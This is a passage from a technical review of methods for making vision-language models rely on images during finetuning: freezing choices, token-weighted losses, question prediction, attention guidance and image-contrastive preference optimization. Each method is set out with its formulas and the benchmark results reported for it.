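|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.284 (1.81) | 0.479 (1.37) | 0.024 (1.67) |
| Encoder first, then everything | 0.292 (5.09) | 0.470 (1.76) | 0.022 (2.52) |
| Forced balance, 10⁻⁵ | 0.304 (1.44) | 0.468 (1.24) | 0.024 (1.70) |

Forcing balance gave the best captions for underwater photographs but the worst of these three methods for aerial ones. Training the encoder first left the largest imbalance on the underwater set, yet produced better captions there than lowering the learning rate. Across five methods, closeness to balance correlated only weakly with BLEU-4 on each dataset. Ordinary training did worse at 10⁻⁴ than at 10⁻⁵ on all three datasets, so the learning rate was a more dependable setting to adjust.

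The study covers one small model with three random seeds and leaves out methods that adapt the balance during training, such as the one in *See-Saw Modality Balance*. It also measures caption quality rather than dependence on the image. More fundamentally, gradient size is a poor measure of neglect because the encoder's gradient is small whenever the model already answers correctly, whether from the text or from the image. In the puzzle experiment, the encoder was frozen and received no updates, the most extreme imbalance possible, and the model still learned to use the images better. Unequal gradients may be a reason to test for neglect with swapped images or counterfactual pairs, but they can't replace such a test.

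### Settings for a few hundred examples

For a current VLM, the best-supported starting point is LoRA in the language model with the encoder and connector frozen. The evidence comes mainly from the 500 puzzles, where this setup generalised to a new prompt layout and training only the connector did not. Nobody appears to have trained with every option on a few hundred examples and compared how much the answers depend on the image. LoRA doesn't stop the model from ignoring the image if the wording of the questions gives the answers away, so the dataset needs fixing first. If the dataset can't be fixed, Image-LoRA is worth trying, but it requires custom code that applies the correction only at image positions, both during and after training.

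The classifier from the puzzle experiment can help decide whether to train the encoder. An inspector with 50 photographs of good parts and 50 of defective ones can average the encoder's vectors for most of each group, then check whether the vectors for the remaining photographs are closer to their own group's average. If so, the encoder can probably stay frozen. Otherwise, the defect may be missing from the vectors, or it may be so small that averaging over the whole image hides it. Repeating the check on enlarged crops before training the encoder helps distinguish these cases.

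Mixing in general questions about images is a sensible precaution against overfitting to one question format, but its effect on visual neglect is untested. A low learning rate is also a sensible precaution, but its effect on visual neglect is untested too, and the published values don't transfer directly to small datasets. Ten passes over 300 examples in batches of 16 take about 190 steps, compared with 80,000 in the ImageNet experiment. Training the whole language model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ could leave it almost unchanged after so few steps.

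Most of the exact numbers in finetuning recipes are set by convention. *OnceSelect* (2026) uses a LoRA rank of 128 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the connector. Luo and colleagues use a rank of 8 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and Li and colleagues use the same rank with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. All are reasonable to try, but the choice between them should depend on performance on held-out counterfactual pairs as well as accuracy.

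## Changing the training loss so that the image counts

The ordinary next-token loss weights every answer token equally, so a model can lower it as much by learning to predict a stock phrase as by learning to recognise a cracked part. Freezing part of the model or lowering the learning rate doesn't change this loss.

In *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) annotated 100 web captions and found that only 31.3% of the words related directly to the image. In one example, "house", "front yard" and "lawn" describe the photograph, and the rest of the caption gives the address and sale price. Answers in a finetuning set usually relate more closely to the image than web captions do, but inspection reports written in full sentences also contain many predictable phrases.

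Several methods change the loss to make the image matter more. (Preference losses, which compare a better answer with a worse one, are a separate family.)

### Giving image-related words more weight

Chen and colleagues' method, PRIOR, uses a text-only language model to find the words that are hard to predict without the image. If q is the probability this model gives to a token of the caption, the token's weight is

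wₜ = 1 − q(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

For a caption of T tokens, the VLM then minimises

L = −Σₜ (T wₜ / Σⱼ wⱼ) log p(yₜ | v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here is the calculation for a short caption with invented probabilities:

| | a | brown | dog | on | the | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only probability q | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 − q | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Weight in the loss | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

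The word "brown" now counts three times as much as "a". The weights average 1, so the loss stays at its usual scale and the learning rate needs no adjustment.

This scaling has a drawback for question answering. If the answer is a single token, its weight is w₁/w₁ = 1, whatever its text-only probability. PRIOR shifts emphasis between the tokens of one answer, but not from examples that can be answered from the text alone to examples that need the image. Scaling the weights over a whole batch would shift emphasis between examples, but Chen and colleagues don't test it.

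Llama-3-8B, finetuned on about 5 million captions, provided q. A connector between a CLIP image encoder and Llama-3.2-3B was then trained on about 3 million image-caption pairs, followed by 20 steps of instruction finetuning so that the model could answer test questions. PRIOR raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 18.6% relative to ordinary training. In a model without a separate image encoder, the average gain was 7.9%.

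About half of the larger gain disappeared with more finetuning. After 20 steps of instruction finetuning, the perception score on the MME benchmark was 576 with ordinary training and 918 with PRIOR, but after 1,000 steps the scores were 947 and 1,038. The average gain over the six scores was then about 9%. The gain in accuracy on the object test POPE held up better, with 77.1% for PRIOR against 70.3% for ordinary training.

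The text-only model has to be fitted to the style of the captions. With an off-the-shelf Llama-3-8B, POPE accuracy was no better than with ordinary training, and the MMBench score fell from 38.3 to 31.4. This requirement is a problem for small datasets, because a text-only model finetuned on a few hundred answers may memorise them and then assign every word a high probability. The cross-validation that Brown and colleagues use to audit datasets would avoid this, but nobody appears to have combined it with this loss.

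PRIOR also gives high weights to words that can't be predicted from either the text or the image. In a caption about a ceramic vase, "Mikhail", the maker's first name, gets a weight of 0.98 before scaling, while "ceramic" gets 0.55. In an inspection report, serial numbers and dates would get high weights for the same reason, and training would push the model to state details that the photograph doesn't show. Lee and Hwang's visual information gain, which they use to select examples and tokens, gives such words a score near zero because the image doesn't make them more probable. But computing that score requires a VLM that can already use the image.

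Chen and colleagues also compared PRIOR with losses that train the model to match images with captions or to reconstruct the image. POPE accuracy was between 67.5% and 69.3% with these losses, compared with 75.0% with PRIOR. Weighting words by their rarity gave 70.4%.

### Predicting the question as well as the answer

Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, add the question to the loss. If the question has tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the model minimises

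L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | v, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − Σₜ log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The second sum is the ordinary loss on the answer. The first is the loss on the question, which the image can help lower because the image comes before the question in the sequence. When the model predicts the opening words of the question, it has only the image and its general knowledge of what people ask. A photograph of a dog makes a question about a dog more likely. On average, the image can lower the loss on the question by at most H(Q) − H(Q | V), which is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the question.

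If every photograph in a dataset comes with the same question, this difference is zero and the extra loss teaches the model nothing about the images. But suppose inspectors ask "Where is the crack?" only about cracked parts. The question then reveals that the part is cracked, but to predict the question, the model has to detect the crack in the photograph, so the extra loss trains it to use the image. The model could still rely on the wording when it answers, and no experiment has tested this case.

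Zhou and colleagues exclude from the loss any text unrelated to the image, such as the markers for the user's turn and frequent sentences like "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." For the smallest of their models, built on Qwen2-0.5B, excluding all of this text raised the average gain over eight benchmarks from 6% to 11%.

They finetuned five models, from TinyLLaVA with 0.5 billion parameters to LLaVA-1.5-13B, on 665,000 examples or more. Average scores over 16 benchmarks were 5.6 to 8.5% higher than with ordinary finetuning. Scores rose by only 0.2 to 1.5% on general visual questions, but by 11.5 to 17.6% on captioning. Much of the captioning gain came from one test. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score for describing a marked region of a photograph rose by 42%, while the other four captioning scores rose by 2 to 7%.

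Reading text in images also improved, by 3.9 to 8.8%. Zhou and colleagues point out that some training instructions list words visible in the picture, so predicting those instructions also trains the model to read.

A test of dependence on the image compared the log-probability of the correct answer given the real image with its log-probability given random noise instead. The difference was 9% larger after training with the extra loss. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark score, but it comes only from the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

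They also varied the amount of data for this model. The average gain over eight benchmarks was 5.9% with 40% of the examples, 13.0% with 60% and 9.3% with 80%. The gain was smallest with the least data, but it should have been largest there if the extra loss mainly compensated for scarce data. However, even the smallest set had about 266,000 examples.

The gain also depended on the type of data. When most of the training examples were ordinary questions and answers, scores on four benchmarks rose by an average of 21%, but nearly all of that came from the benchmark on describing marked regions. The other three scores rose by about 3% on average, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell by one point. When the instructions were mainly fixed phrases and coordinates, there was almost no gain.

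The method lengthens training by less than 1%, because the model already processes the question's tokens and the loss only has to include more of them.

### Learning the style of the data first

As noted in the previous section, a connector can learn to add the same signal to every image. Such a signal can make the language model adopt the style of the training captions, which lowers the loss without conveying anything about the picture. In *Decoupled Proxy Alignment*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to remove this incentive by adapting the language model to that style before training the connector.

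Tan and colleagues found that a VLM built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 49.0 on eight benchmarks when trained with detailed captions written by GPT-4, slightly below its 49.9 with shorter, noisier captions. VLMs built on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did better with the detailed captions. To investigate this puzzling result, the researchers measured how training changed the Qwen model's loss on individual words in a sample of 100 captions. With the detailed captions, the loss tended to rise on words describing the picture. In one caption, it fell on "captures" and "a lively scene of" but rose on "soccer" and "ball".

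They first train LoRA weights in the language model on the captions alone. This proxy model learns how the captions are phrased. They then freeze the proxy and train the connector on the images and captions together. Finally, they join this connector to the original language model and finetune both on instructions.

Suppose the original language model gives "captures" a probability of 0.1 after "The image", and the proxy gives it 0.9. The error signal from the earlier section, p − t, then shrinks in size from 0.9 to 0.1, so the word has much less influence on the connector. "Soccer" is still hard to predict from the text, so most of the remaining error concerns the image.

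This is the same mechanism that leaves the visual weights without a training signal when the text predicts the answers. The mechanism helps only while the proxy learns the phrasing but not the content. On a few hundred examples, the proxy could memorise the answers and leave the connector with nothing to learn. Tan and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained the proxy without LoRA. The proxy overfitted some of the captions, and the loss in later training fell and then rose.

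The method also weights tokens, both when training the connector and during instruction finetuning. The weight starts from the difference

δₜ = p(yₜ | v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

limited to the range from 0.05 to 0.5. (During instruction finetuning, both probabilities also depend on the question.) If the image raises the probability of "brown" from 0.10 to 0.70, the weight is 0.5. If it raises that of "the" from 0.70 to 0.72, the weight is 0.05. The method then smooths these values over neighbouring tokens and rescales them. An unpredictable name gets the minimum weight, which avoids PRIOR's problem with "Mikhail".

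Removing the minimum weight on each token lowered the score on NaturalBench, which asks each question about two images with different answers, from 20.5 to 9.7. But Lee and Hwang improved their models by leaving low-scoring tokens out of the loss, so the effect evidently depends on the set-up. Keeping some weight on every token is the safer choice when the dataset is small and there is no room for many trials.

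Tan and colleagues tested the full method with three language models and three sets of captions. In all nine combinations, the average score over eight benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 2.9 points and the NaturalBench score rose by 0.5 to 4.4 points. The NaturalBench gains are better evidence that the models use the image, because that benchmark's images are paired.

Most of the benefit came from the token weights. For the Qwen model, the average score on four vision-centred tests was 43.8 with ordinary training, 46.1 with the proxy alone, 47.2 with the weights alone and 47.6 with both. The full method increased training time by 33%, from 6.4 to 8.5 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and memory use by about 20%.

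With 5 or 10% of the data, the full method did worse than ordinary training, though 5% of the instruction set is still about 37,000 examples. Both versions scored close to zero on most of the vision-centred tests, far below what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions. The models therefore probably weren't giving usable answers, which makes it hard to tell whether they used the image. All the models also started with an untrained connector, whereas someone who finetunes a released VLM starts with one that works.

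### Rewarding attention to the image

Attention offers another way to change the loss. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, finetune VLMs to write reasoning steps before the answer and reward them for attending to the image while they write. Let Aₜ be the share of attention that goes from reasoning token t to the image tokens, averaged over all layers and attention heads. For T reasoning tokens, the extra loss is

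−(1/T) Σₜ log Aₜ,

which is 2.30 if the share is always 10% and 0.69 if it is 50%. The training data don't indicate where the evidence is, so attention to any part of the image lowers the loss. A second extra term discourages the model from settling on the answer early in the reasoning.

One objection to this loss is that a model can attend to the image without using it. An attention weight determines how much of an image vector enters a computation, but later layers can discard the result. The loss also averages over all heads, so a model can lower it by increasing attention to the image in heads that hardly affect the answer.

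Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that attention alone doesn't show whether the reasoning relies on the image, and they measure visual dependence separately. At each reasoning step, they take the log-probability of the correct answer given the real image and subtract its log-probability given a blank one, then average the differences. A score of 0.43 means that the real image typically makes the correct answer about 1.5 times as likely as the blank one does.

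An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes with simple objects, supports the objection. The full method lowered the ratio of image attention during the answer to image attention during the reasoning from 0.386 with ordinary finetuning to 0.230. But visual dependence was only 0.43, compared with 0.41 after ordinary finetuning and 0.49 before finetuning. Accuracy was 86.5% with the full method and 84.2% with ordinary finetuning.

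The results were better on the smallest training set, 1,500 questions from CV-Bench:

| Model | Dependence before finetuning | After ordinary finetuning | After attention-guided finetuning | Accuracy, ordinary → attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 79.5% → 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 79.5% → 81.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.31 | 62.0% → 63.4% |
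| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 75.9% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 66.9% → 74.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 75.5% → 79.1% |

Ordinary finetuning lowered the visual dependence score in five of the six models. Attention-guided finetuning gave a higher score than ordinary finetuning in all six, and in four it raised the score above its starting level. Four of the accuracy gains are below two points on a test of 1,140 questions, so they could be noise.

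Sinha and colleagues repeated the measurement with blurred images instead of blank ones, using the three larger models and training sets of 15,000 chart questions and 10,000 CLEVR questions. Ordinary finetuning lowered dependence on the image in all six comparisons. With attention-guided finetuning, the drop was between a quarter and two thirds smaller. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's dependence score on charts was 0.93 before finetuning, 0.54 after ordinary finetuning and 0.78 after attention-guided finetuning.

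A model with a lower score may still use the image. The measurement gives the model reasoning steps from a reference solution, and these steps already describe what is in the picture. A model that has learned to use written steps therefore depends less on the image by the time it answers.

The researchers also ran a test that doesn't rely on attention. They took 500 questions that all the methods answered correctly and covered the part of the image that contained the evidence. Confidence in the correct answer fell about twice as far after attention-guided finetuning as after ordinary finetuning on CLEVR, and nearly three times as far on charts. This suggests that the extra terms make the model use the relevant evidence more, although the researchers didn't cover an irrelevant part of the image for comparison.

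The method needs no extra parameters or passes through the model. But the software has to make the attention weights available during training, which the fastest implementations usually don't. The method also requires reasoning steps for every training example. Sinha and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write and check them, so someone with specialist images would need a model or an expert who can describe those images correctly.

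### Withholding the loss when the inputs disagree

*Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies classifying a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative, a task in which words and images often conflict. For example, a sarcastic speaker may say something cheerful with a sour face. Unlike a standard VLM, the paper's model combines precomputed features of the words, voice and video in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

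Their method, CoVeR, also runs the model on one input at a time. Each single-input prediction, or judge, trains on a label for that input alone, such as an annotator's rating of the words without the video. If the audio or video judge confidently contradicts the text judge, the method withholds the loss on the joint prediction for that clip. With ŷ as the joint prediction and ŷⱼ as the judges' predictions, the main loss applies to

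ỹ = ŷ + Σⱼ wⱼ(ŷⱼ − ŷ),

where training treats each ŷⱼ as a constant. If no judge contradicts the text judge, all the weights are zero and the joint prediction trains as usual. If one does, its weight is 1, ŷ cancels out, and the joint prediction gets no gradient from the main loss. If both do, each has a weight of one half, with the same effect.

Suppose scores run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the sarcastic clip has a text score of 0.8, a video score of 0.2 and a correct joint score of 0.2. Ordinary training would push the joint prediction towards 0.2 despite the cheerful words, while the text judge trains the same weights to score those words as positive. CoVeR avoids this conflict by leaving the clip out of the joint loss.

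This is almost the opposite of Deng and colleagues' remedy, which is to finetune models on examples with misleading text. When Wang and colleagues gave conflicting clips five times the usual weight, accuracy on those clips rose from 21.7% to 24.4% in one dataset but fell from 58.6% to 52.3% in another. With CoVeR, accuracy was 28.3% in the first dataset and 59.5% in the second. The test sets had only 36 and 73 conflicting clips, so a few clips account for most of these differences.

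They collected 900 clips for a larger test. In 620, the words suggest the wrong sentiment. In the other 280, the words suggest the right sentiment, but the face or a gesture is misleading.

| System | Words misleading | Words right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silent video | 61.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silent video and transcript | 13.2% | 99.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' model, ordinary training | 58.8% | 93.1% |
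| The same model with CoVeR | 61.7% | 93.6% |
| Always "negative" | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, transcript only | 5.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, transcript only, answers inverted | 94.4% | 0.7% |

Adding the transcript to the video lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the misleading clips by 48 points, a clear case of text overriding visual evidence. But high accuracy on these clips doesn't prove that a model uses the video. As the last row shows, inverting the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, gives the correct answer on 94.4% of them. This is because the researchers kept a clip only if at least three of four text-only models, including Qwen2.5-7B, misread its transcript. The inverted answers are wrong on almost all clips outside this set.

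CoVeR itself raised accuracy on the misleading clips by only 2.9 points. The standard deviation across three training runs was 2.8 points, and always answering "negative" would be just as accurate. A more informative comparison uses the misleading clips that each model solved from audio and video alone. Adding the text still caused errors on 30.1% of these clips with CoVeR, compared with 32.2% with ordinary training.

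Each pass over the data took 5.7 times as long with CoVeR, although answering takes no longer than before. CoVeR also needs each input to mean something on its own. A face can look unhappy without a transcript, but a photograph of a machine part has no answer until someone asks a question, such as which screw is missing. The method could suit a dataset that pairs photographs with inspectors' notes and always asks the same question. When the questions vary, there is no obvious label for an image-only judge.

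### How much data the tests used

The training sets range from about a thousand clips to millions of captions, and the methods with the smallest training sets need the most specialised labels.

| Method | Training examples | Size of the language model | Added cost | Evidence on image use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights (Chen and colleagues) | About 3 million | 3 and 8 billion | Training a text-only model on 5 million captions | Benchmark scores only |
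| Predicting the question (Zhou and colleagues) | 266,000 to 665,000 or more | 0.5 to 13 billion | Under 1% more time | Real image against noise, smallest model only |
| Proxy and word weights (Tan and colleagues) | About 37,000 to 737,000 instructions, plus captions | 1.5 to 32 billion | 33% more time, 20% more memory | Same question with two images |
| Attention to the image (Sinha and colleagues) | 1,500 to 15,000 | 3 to 12 billion | Reasoning steps and access to attention weights | Blank, blurred and partly covered images |
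| Single-input judges (Wang and colleagues) | 1,284 to 16,326 | 0.6 billion | 5.7 times the training time, single-input labels | Errors caused by adding text |

None of these studies trained on a few hundred examples. If a model trained on so few can predict every training answer from the text with certainty, each term −log p is zero, and so is the weighted sum, whatever the weights. Weighting tokens can change what the model learns first, but it cannot give a perfect text-only solution a higher loss than one that uses the image. Pairing each question with images that require different answers can raise the loss of a text-only solution.

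Training the model to predict the question partly avoids this limitation, because the question comes before the answer and the model can't use the answer's wording to predict it. It is also the easiest of these changes to make, so it is a reasonable first experiment when the questions vary with the images. But a large model could still memorise a few hundred questions from incidental details of the images.

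## Training on preferences and rewards

The losses in the previous section train a model to reproduce a given answer. Developers can also train on comparisons between a better and a worse answer, or have the model write its own answers and reward the good ones. They usually do this after supervised finetuning, often to reduce hallucinations, which are statements about things the image doesn't show. But the wording of an answer can reveal that it is the better one, so the model can learn text shortcuts here too. Preference datasets are also often small, because a person or another model has to judge every comparison. The experiments below with direct preference optimization use about 2,000 to 22,000 comparisons, while supervised finetuning of LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 examples.

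### Why text alone can satisfy a preference loss

A comparison consists of an image v, a question x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The older way to use such data is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then to train the VLM to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for text-only models in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this training and defines the reward of an answer as

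r(v, x, y) = β log [p(y | v, x) / p₀(y | v, x)],

where p is the probability from the model in training, p₀ is the probability from the frozen copy, and β is a constant such as 0.1. The loss is

L = −log σ(r(v, x, y⁺) − r(v, x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Both rewards start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

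Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference between the two answers into a text part and an image part. If g(y) = log p(y | v, x) − log p(y | x) is the amount by which the image raises an answer's log-probability, then

log p(y⁺ | v, x) − log p(y⁻ | v, x) = [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)] + [g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)].

The loss depends only on the sum, so training can lower it through the first bracket without changing the second. Suppose each answer has 60 tokens, and the chosen answers are plain while the rejected ones are ornate and full of invented detail. If the model learns to multiply the probability of each token in the plain style by 1.28 and divide that of each token in the ornate style by 1.28, the sum grows by about 30. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the model has learned nothing about the images.

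Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show this most clearly in *MDPO*. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons, once with the images and once without. They then tested both versions on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about images, and used GPT-4 to score the answers from 0 to 6. The version trained without images scored about the same or slightly higher. Using more of the comparisons didn't improve ordinary DPO either, so Wang and colleagues conclude that more preference data alone can't stop the model from neglecting the image.

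The experiment is limited because DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, which left little improvement to lose when the images were removed. Although the images in the comparisons gave DPO no measurable benefit, this does not show that the finetuned model ignored images when it answered.

### Comparing the same answer under two images

Their remedy, mDPO, keeps the ordinary loss and adds two terms. The first compares the chosen answer under the original image v⁺ with the same answer under a degraded image v⁻:

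L₁ = −log σ(r(v⁺, x, y⁺) − r(v⁻, x, y⁺)).

Both sides of the comparison have the same question and answer, but one has the original image and the other a degraded version. Because the text is identical, a change in the model's preference for certain wording cancels out. A model that ignores the image gives both sides the same reward, and the loss stays at 0.69. Wang and colleagues create the degraded image by taking a random crop of less than 20% of the original.

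The second term is an anchor for the reward of the chosen answer:

L₂ = −log σ(r(v⁺, x, y⁺) − δ), with δ = 0 by default.

Without the anchor, the model can lower the other losses while making good answers less likely. If the reward of the chosen answer falls to −1 and that of the rejected answer falls to −4, the difference is 3 and the ordinary loss is only 0.05. But with β = 0.1, the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less probable than it was before training. The anchor adds a loss of 1.31, which pushes the chosen answer's probability back up.

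The table shows what each term contributed for Bunny-v1.0-3B. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench answers with a hallucination | Descriptions that name an absent object (Object HalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with the image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
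| DPO with both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate gains. About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHalBench came from 12 questions that assume something false about the picture, as "Where is the crack?" does when the part is undamaged. On these, the average score was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. The improvement was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 2.19 before training, 2.14 with DPO and 2.39 with mDPO.

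A model can also hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, another image-description test, the share of pictured objects included in Bunny's descriptions fell from 75.6% to 67.4% with mDPO. A lower hallucination rate is therefore weaker evidence that a model uses the image than a better score on a test with counterfactual pairs.

### Choosing the rejected images

The choice of degraded image determines what the model must learn to detect. If the image is obviously damaged, the model can reduce the loss by making every answer less likely when an image looks damaged, without checking the detail that decides the answer. If the image still contains that detail, the loss trains the model to treat two equally good images differently. Wang and colleagues found that unrelated images worked less well than their small crops (a score of 2.81 against 2.96), and suggest that unrelated images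 are too easy to tell apart from the originals.

Feng and colleagues look for masks that remove the most important content. They make 30 copies of each photograph, hide a random 9% of each copy, and keep the copy whose CLIP vector is least similar to the original's. They also replace the frozen copy of the model with a simpler loss, which stops once the difference between the two images or the two answers reaches a set size. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, their method scored 3.03 on MMHalBench. Using an all-black image instead gave 2.90, and rotated, cropped or randomly masked images gave between 2.47 and 2.69.

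Training used 22,000 comparisons on 13,000 images, but the method still beat the untrained baseline with 2,800 examples. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions naming an absent object fell from 53.6% to 4.3%. As with mDPO, the share of present objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7% on AMBER.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a single rejected image teaches the model to avoid only one kind of error. Rejecting a green apple may teach it about colour but not about a pear of the right colour. They compare the original image with several rejected ones at once:

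L = log(1 + Σᵢ exp[r(vᵢ⁻, x, y⁺) − r(v⁺, x, y⁺)]).

With one rejected image, this equals mDPO's first term. The training data contained about 5,000 comparisons, each with three rejected photographs. The photographs were chosen using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two images into a few separate factors. The selection favoured photographs that differed from the original in varied ways.

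| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average relative improvement | MMVP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| DPO | 21.1% | 62.7% |
| mDPO | 0.2% | 58.3% |
| Three random rejected images | 22.2% | 60.3% |
| Three selected rejected images | 30.1% | 63.0% |

Random rejected images were hardly better than none, so which images were used mattered more than how many. The average improvement is misleadingly high because one of the nine measures doubled from a low starting value and accounted for more than a third of the total gain. The score on MMVP, which tests fine visual distinctions with pairs of similar images, rose by only 2.3 points. The poor result for mDPO also conflicts with the result Wang and colleagues reported. The two studies used different preference data, so mDPO's advantage over DPO may not carry over to a new dataset.

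There is also a theoretical objection to comparing images. The full reward in DPO includes a term, β log Z(v, x), that depends on the image and the question. This term cancels when comparing two answers for the same image, but not when comparing two images for the same answer. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) points out that the leftover term shifts the boundary between preferred and rejected examples by a different amount for each example.

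A symmetrical version reduces this problem when the second image has its own correct answer. It adds a loss that trains the model to favor the second answer more with the second image than with the first, which makes the leftover terms in the two comparisons equal and opposite. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) also proposes a symmetrical loss. This design suits an inspector who has paired photographs of sound and damaged parts and so doesn't need to corrupt images artificially.

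Image comparisons help only if the preferences reward correct use of the image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,834 comparisons in which an image of a text passage supported a false answer and the chosen answer was the true one. These preferences rewarded disregarding the image. Before training, the model tended to follow whichever input came last. Training slightly reduced its reliance on the image when the image came last, but increased its reliance on the text when the text came last.

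### Text shortcuts in reward models

A separate reward model can learn the same shortcuts and pass them on to any model trained with it. It is usually trained on pairs of answers with the loss −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are its scores for the chosen and the rejected answer. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from InternVL2-8B on each of three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. This gave three tests on the dataset used for training and six on a different dataset.

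The reward models picked the better answer in 91.4% of comparisons on familiar data but only 68.1% on shifted data. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 1.2 points. The rejected answers in one dataset, POVID, were made by inserting errors into correct ones, which often added details irrelevant to the question. The reward model trained on POVID was right in every familiar comparison but in only 47.8% of comparisons in one shifted set, slightly worse than guessing. Text-only models remained accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, so length explains only part of how the models can judge answers without the image.

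To reduce this reliance, they train a second reward model alongside the first on the same comparisons without images. If L is the first model's loss on a comparison and L_text is the second's, the first model's loss gets the weight

w = L_text / (L + L_text).

Suppose the first model gives each answer a 50% probability of being better, so L = 0.69. If the text-only model gives the chosen answer a 95% probability, L_text is 0.05 and the weight is 0.07. If it gives the chosen answer only 10%, L_text is 2.30 and the weight is 0.77. The comparison that the text-only model gets wrong therefore counts eleven times as much as the one it gets right. The text-only model is not needed after training.

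This weighting raised average accuracy on the six shifted tests from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. The reward models also selected one of 64 answers that InternVL2-8B wrote to each question. On MM-Vet, a general test, the standard reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset lowered the score from 43.4 without selection to 39.9, while the weighted version raised it to 44.5.

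As with PRIOR's word weights, a small dataset would probably require cross-validation to keep the text-only model from memorising the answers.

### Do rewards for correct answers increase image use?

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with a simple check of the final answer in place of a reward model. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

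Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. The reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model used the image or guessed from the text.

The correctness reward provides no signal if all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong. If each of five answers has a probability p of being right, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, which is 94% for p = 0.5 but only 5% for p = 0.99. A question that the model can nearly always answer from the text therefore teaches it little about the image, much as in supervised finetuning.

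In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and varied what accompanied each question to test what the images contribute. Before this training, the model scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 6.8% without them.

| Training questions came with | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without images |
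|---|---|---|
| The diagram | 23.8 points | 3.6 points |
| A text based on the diagram | 17.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 4.4 points |
| A grey image | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |

Training without any visual information produced more than half of the gain. For the 7B model, training with grey images produced 78% of it. The pattern was the same on questions for which the original model already gave a usable answer, so learning to give usable answers does not fully explain these gains.

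These results also make tests for visual neglect harder to interpret. The model trained with grey images never saw a diagram during this training, yet its benefit from having the diagram rose from 10.7 to 20.0 points. A larger benefit after finetuning therefore shows that the model's answers depend more on the image, but not that it learned this from the training images. Checking that requires training a second model without them.

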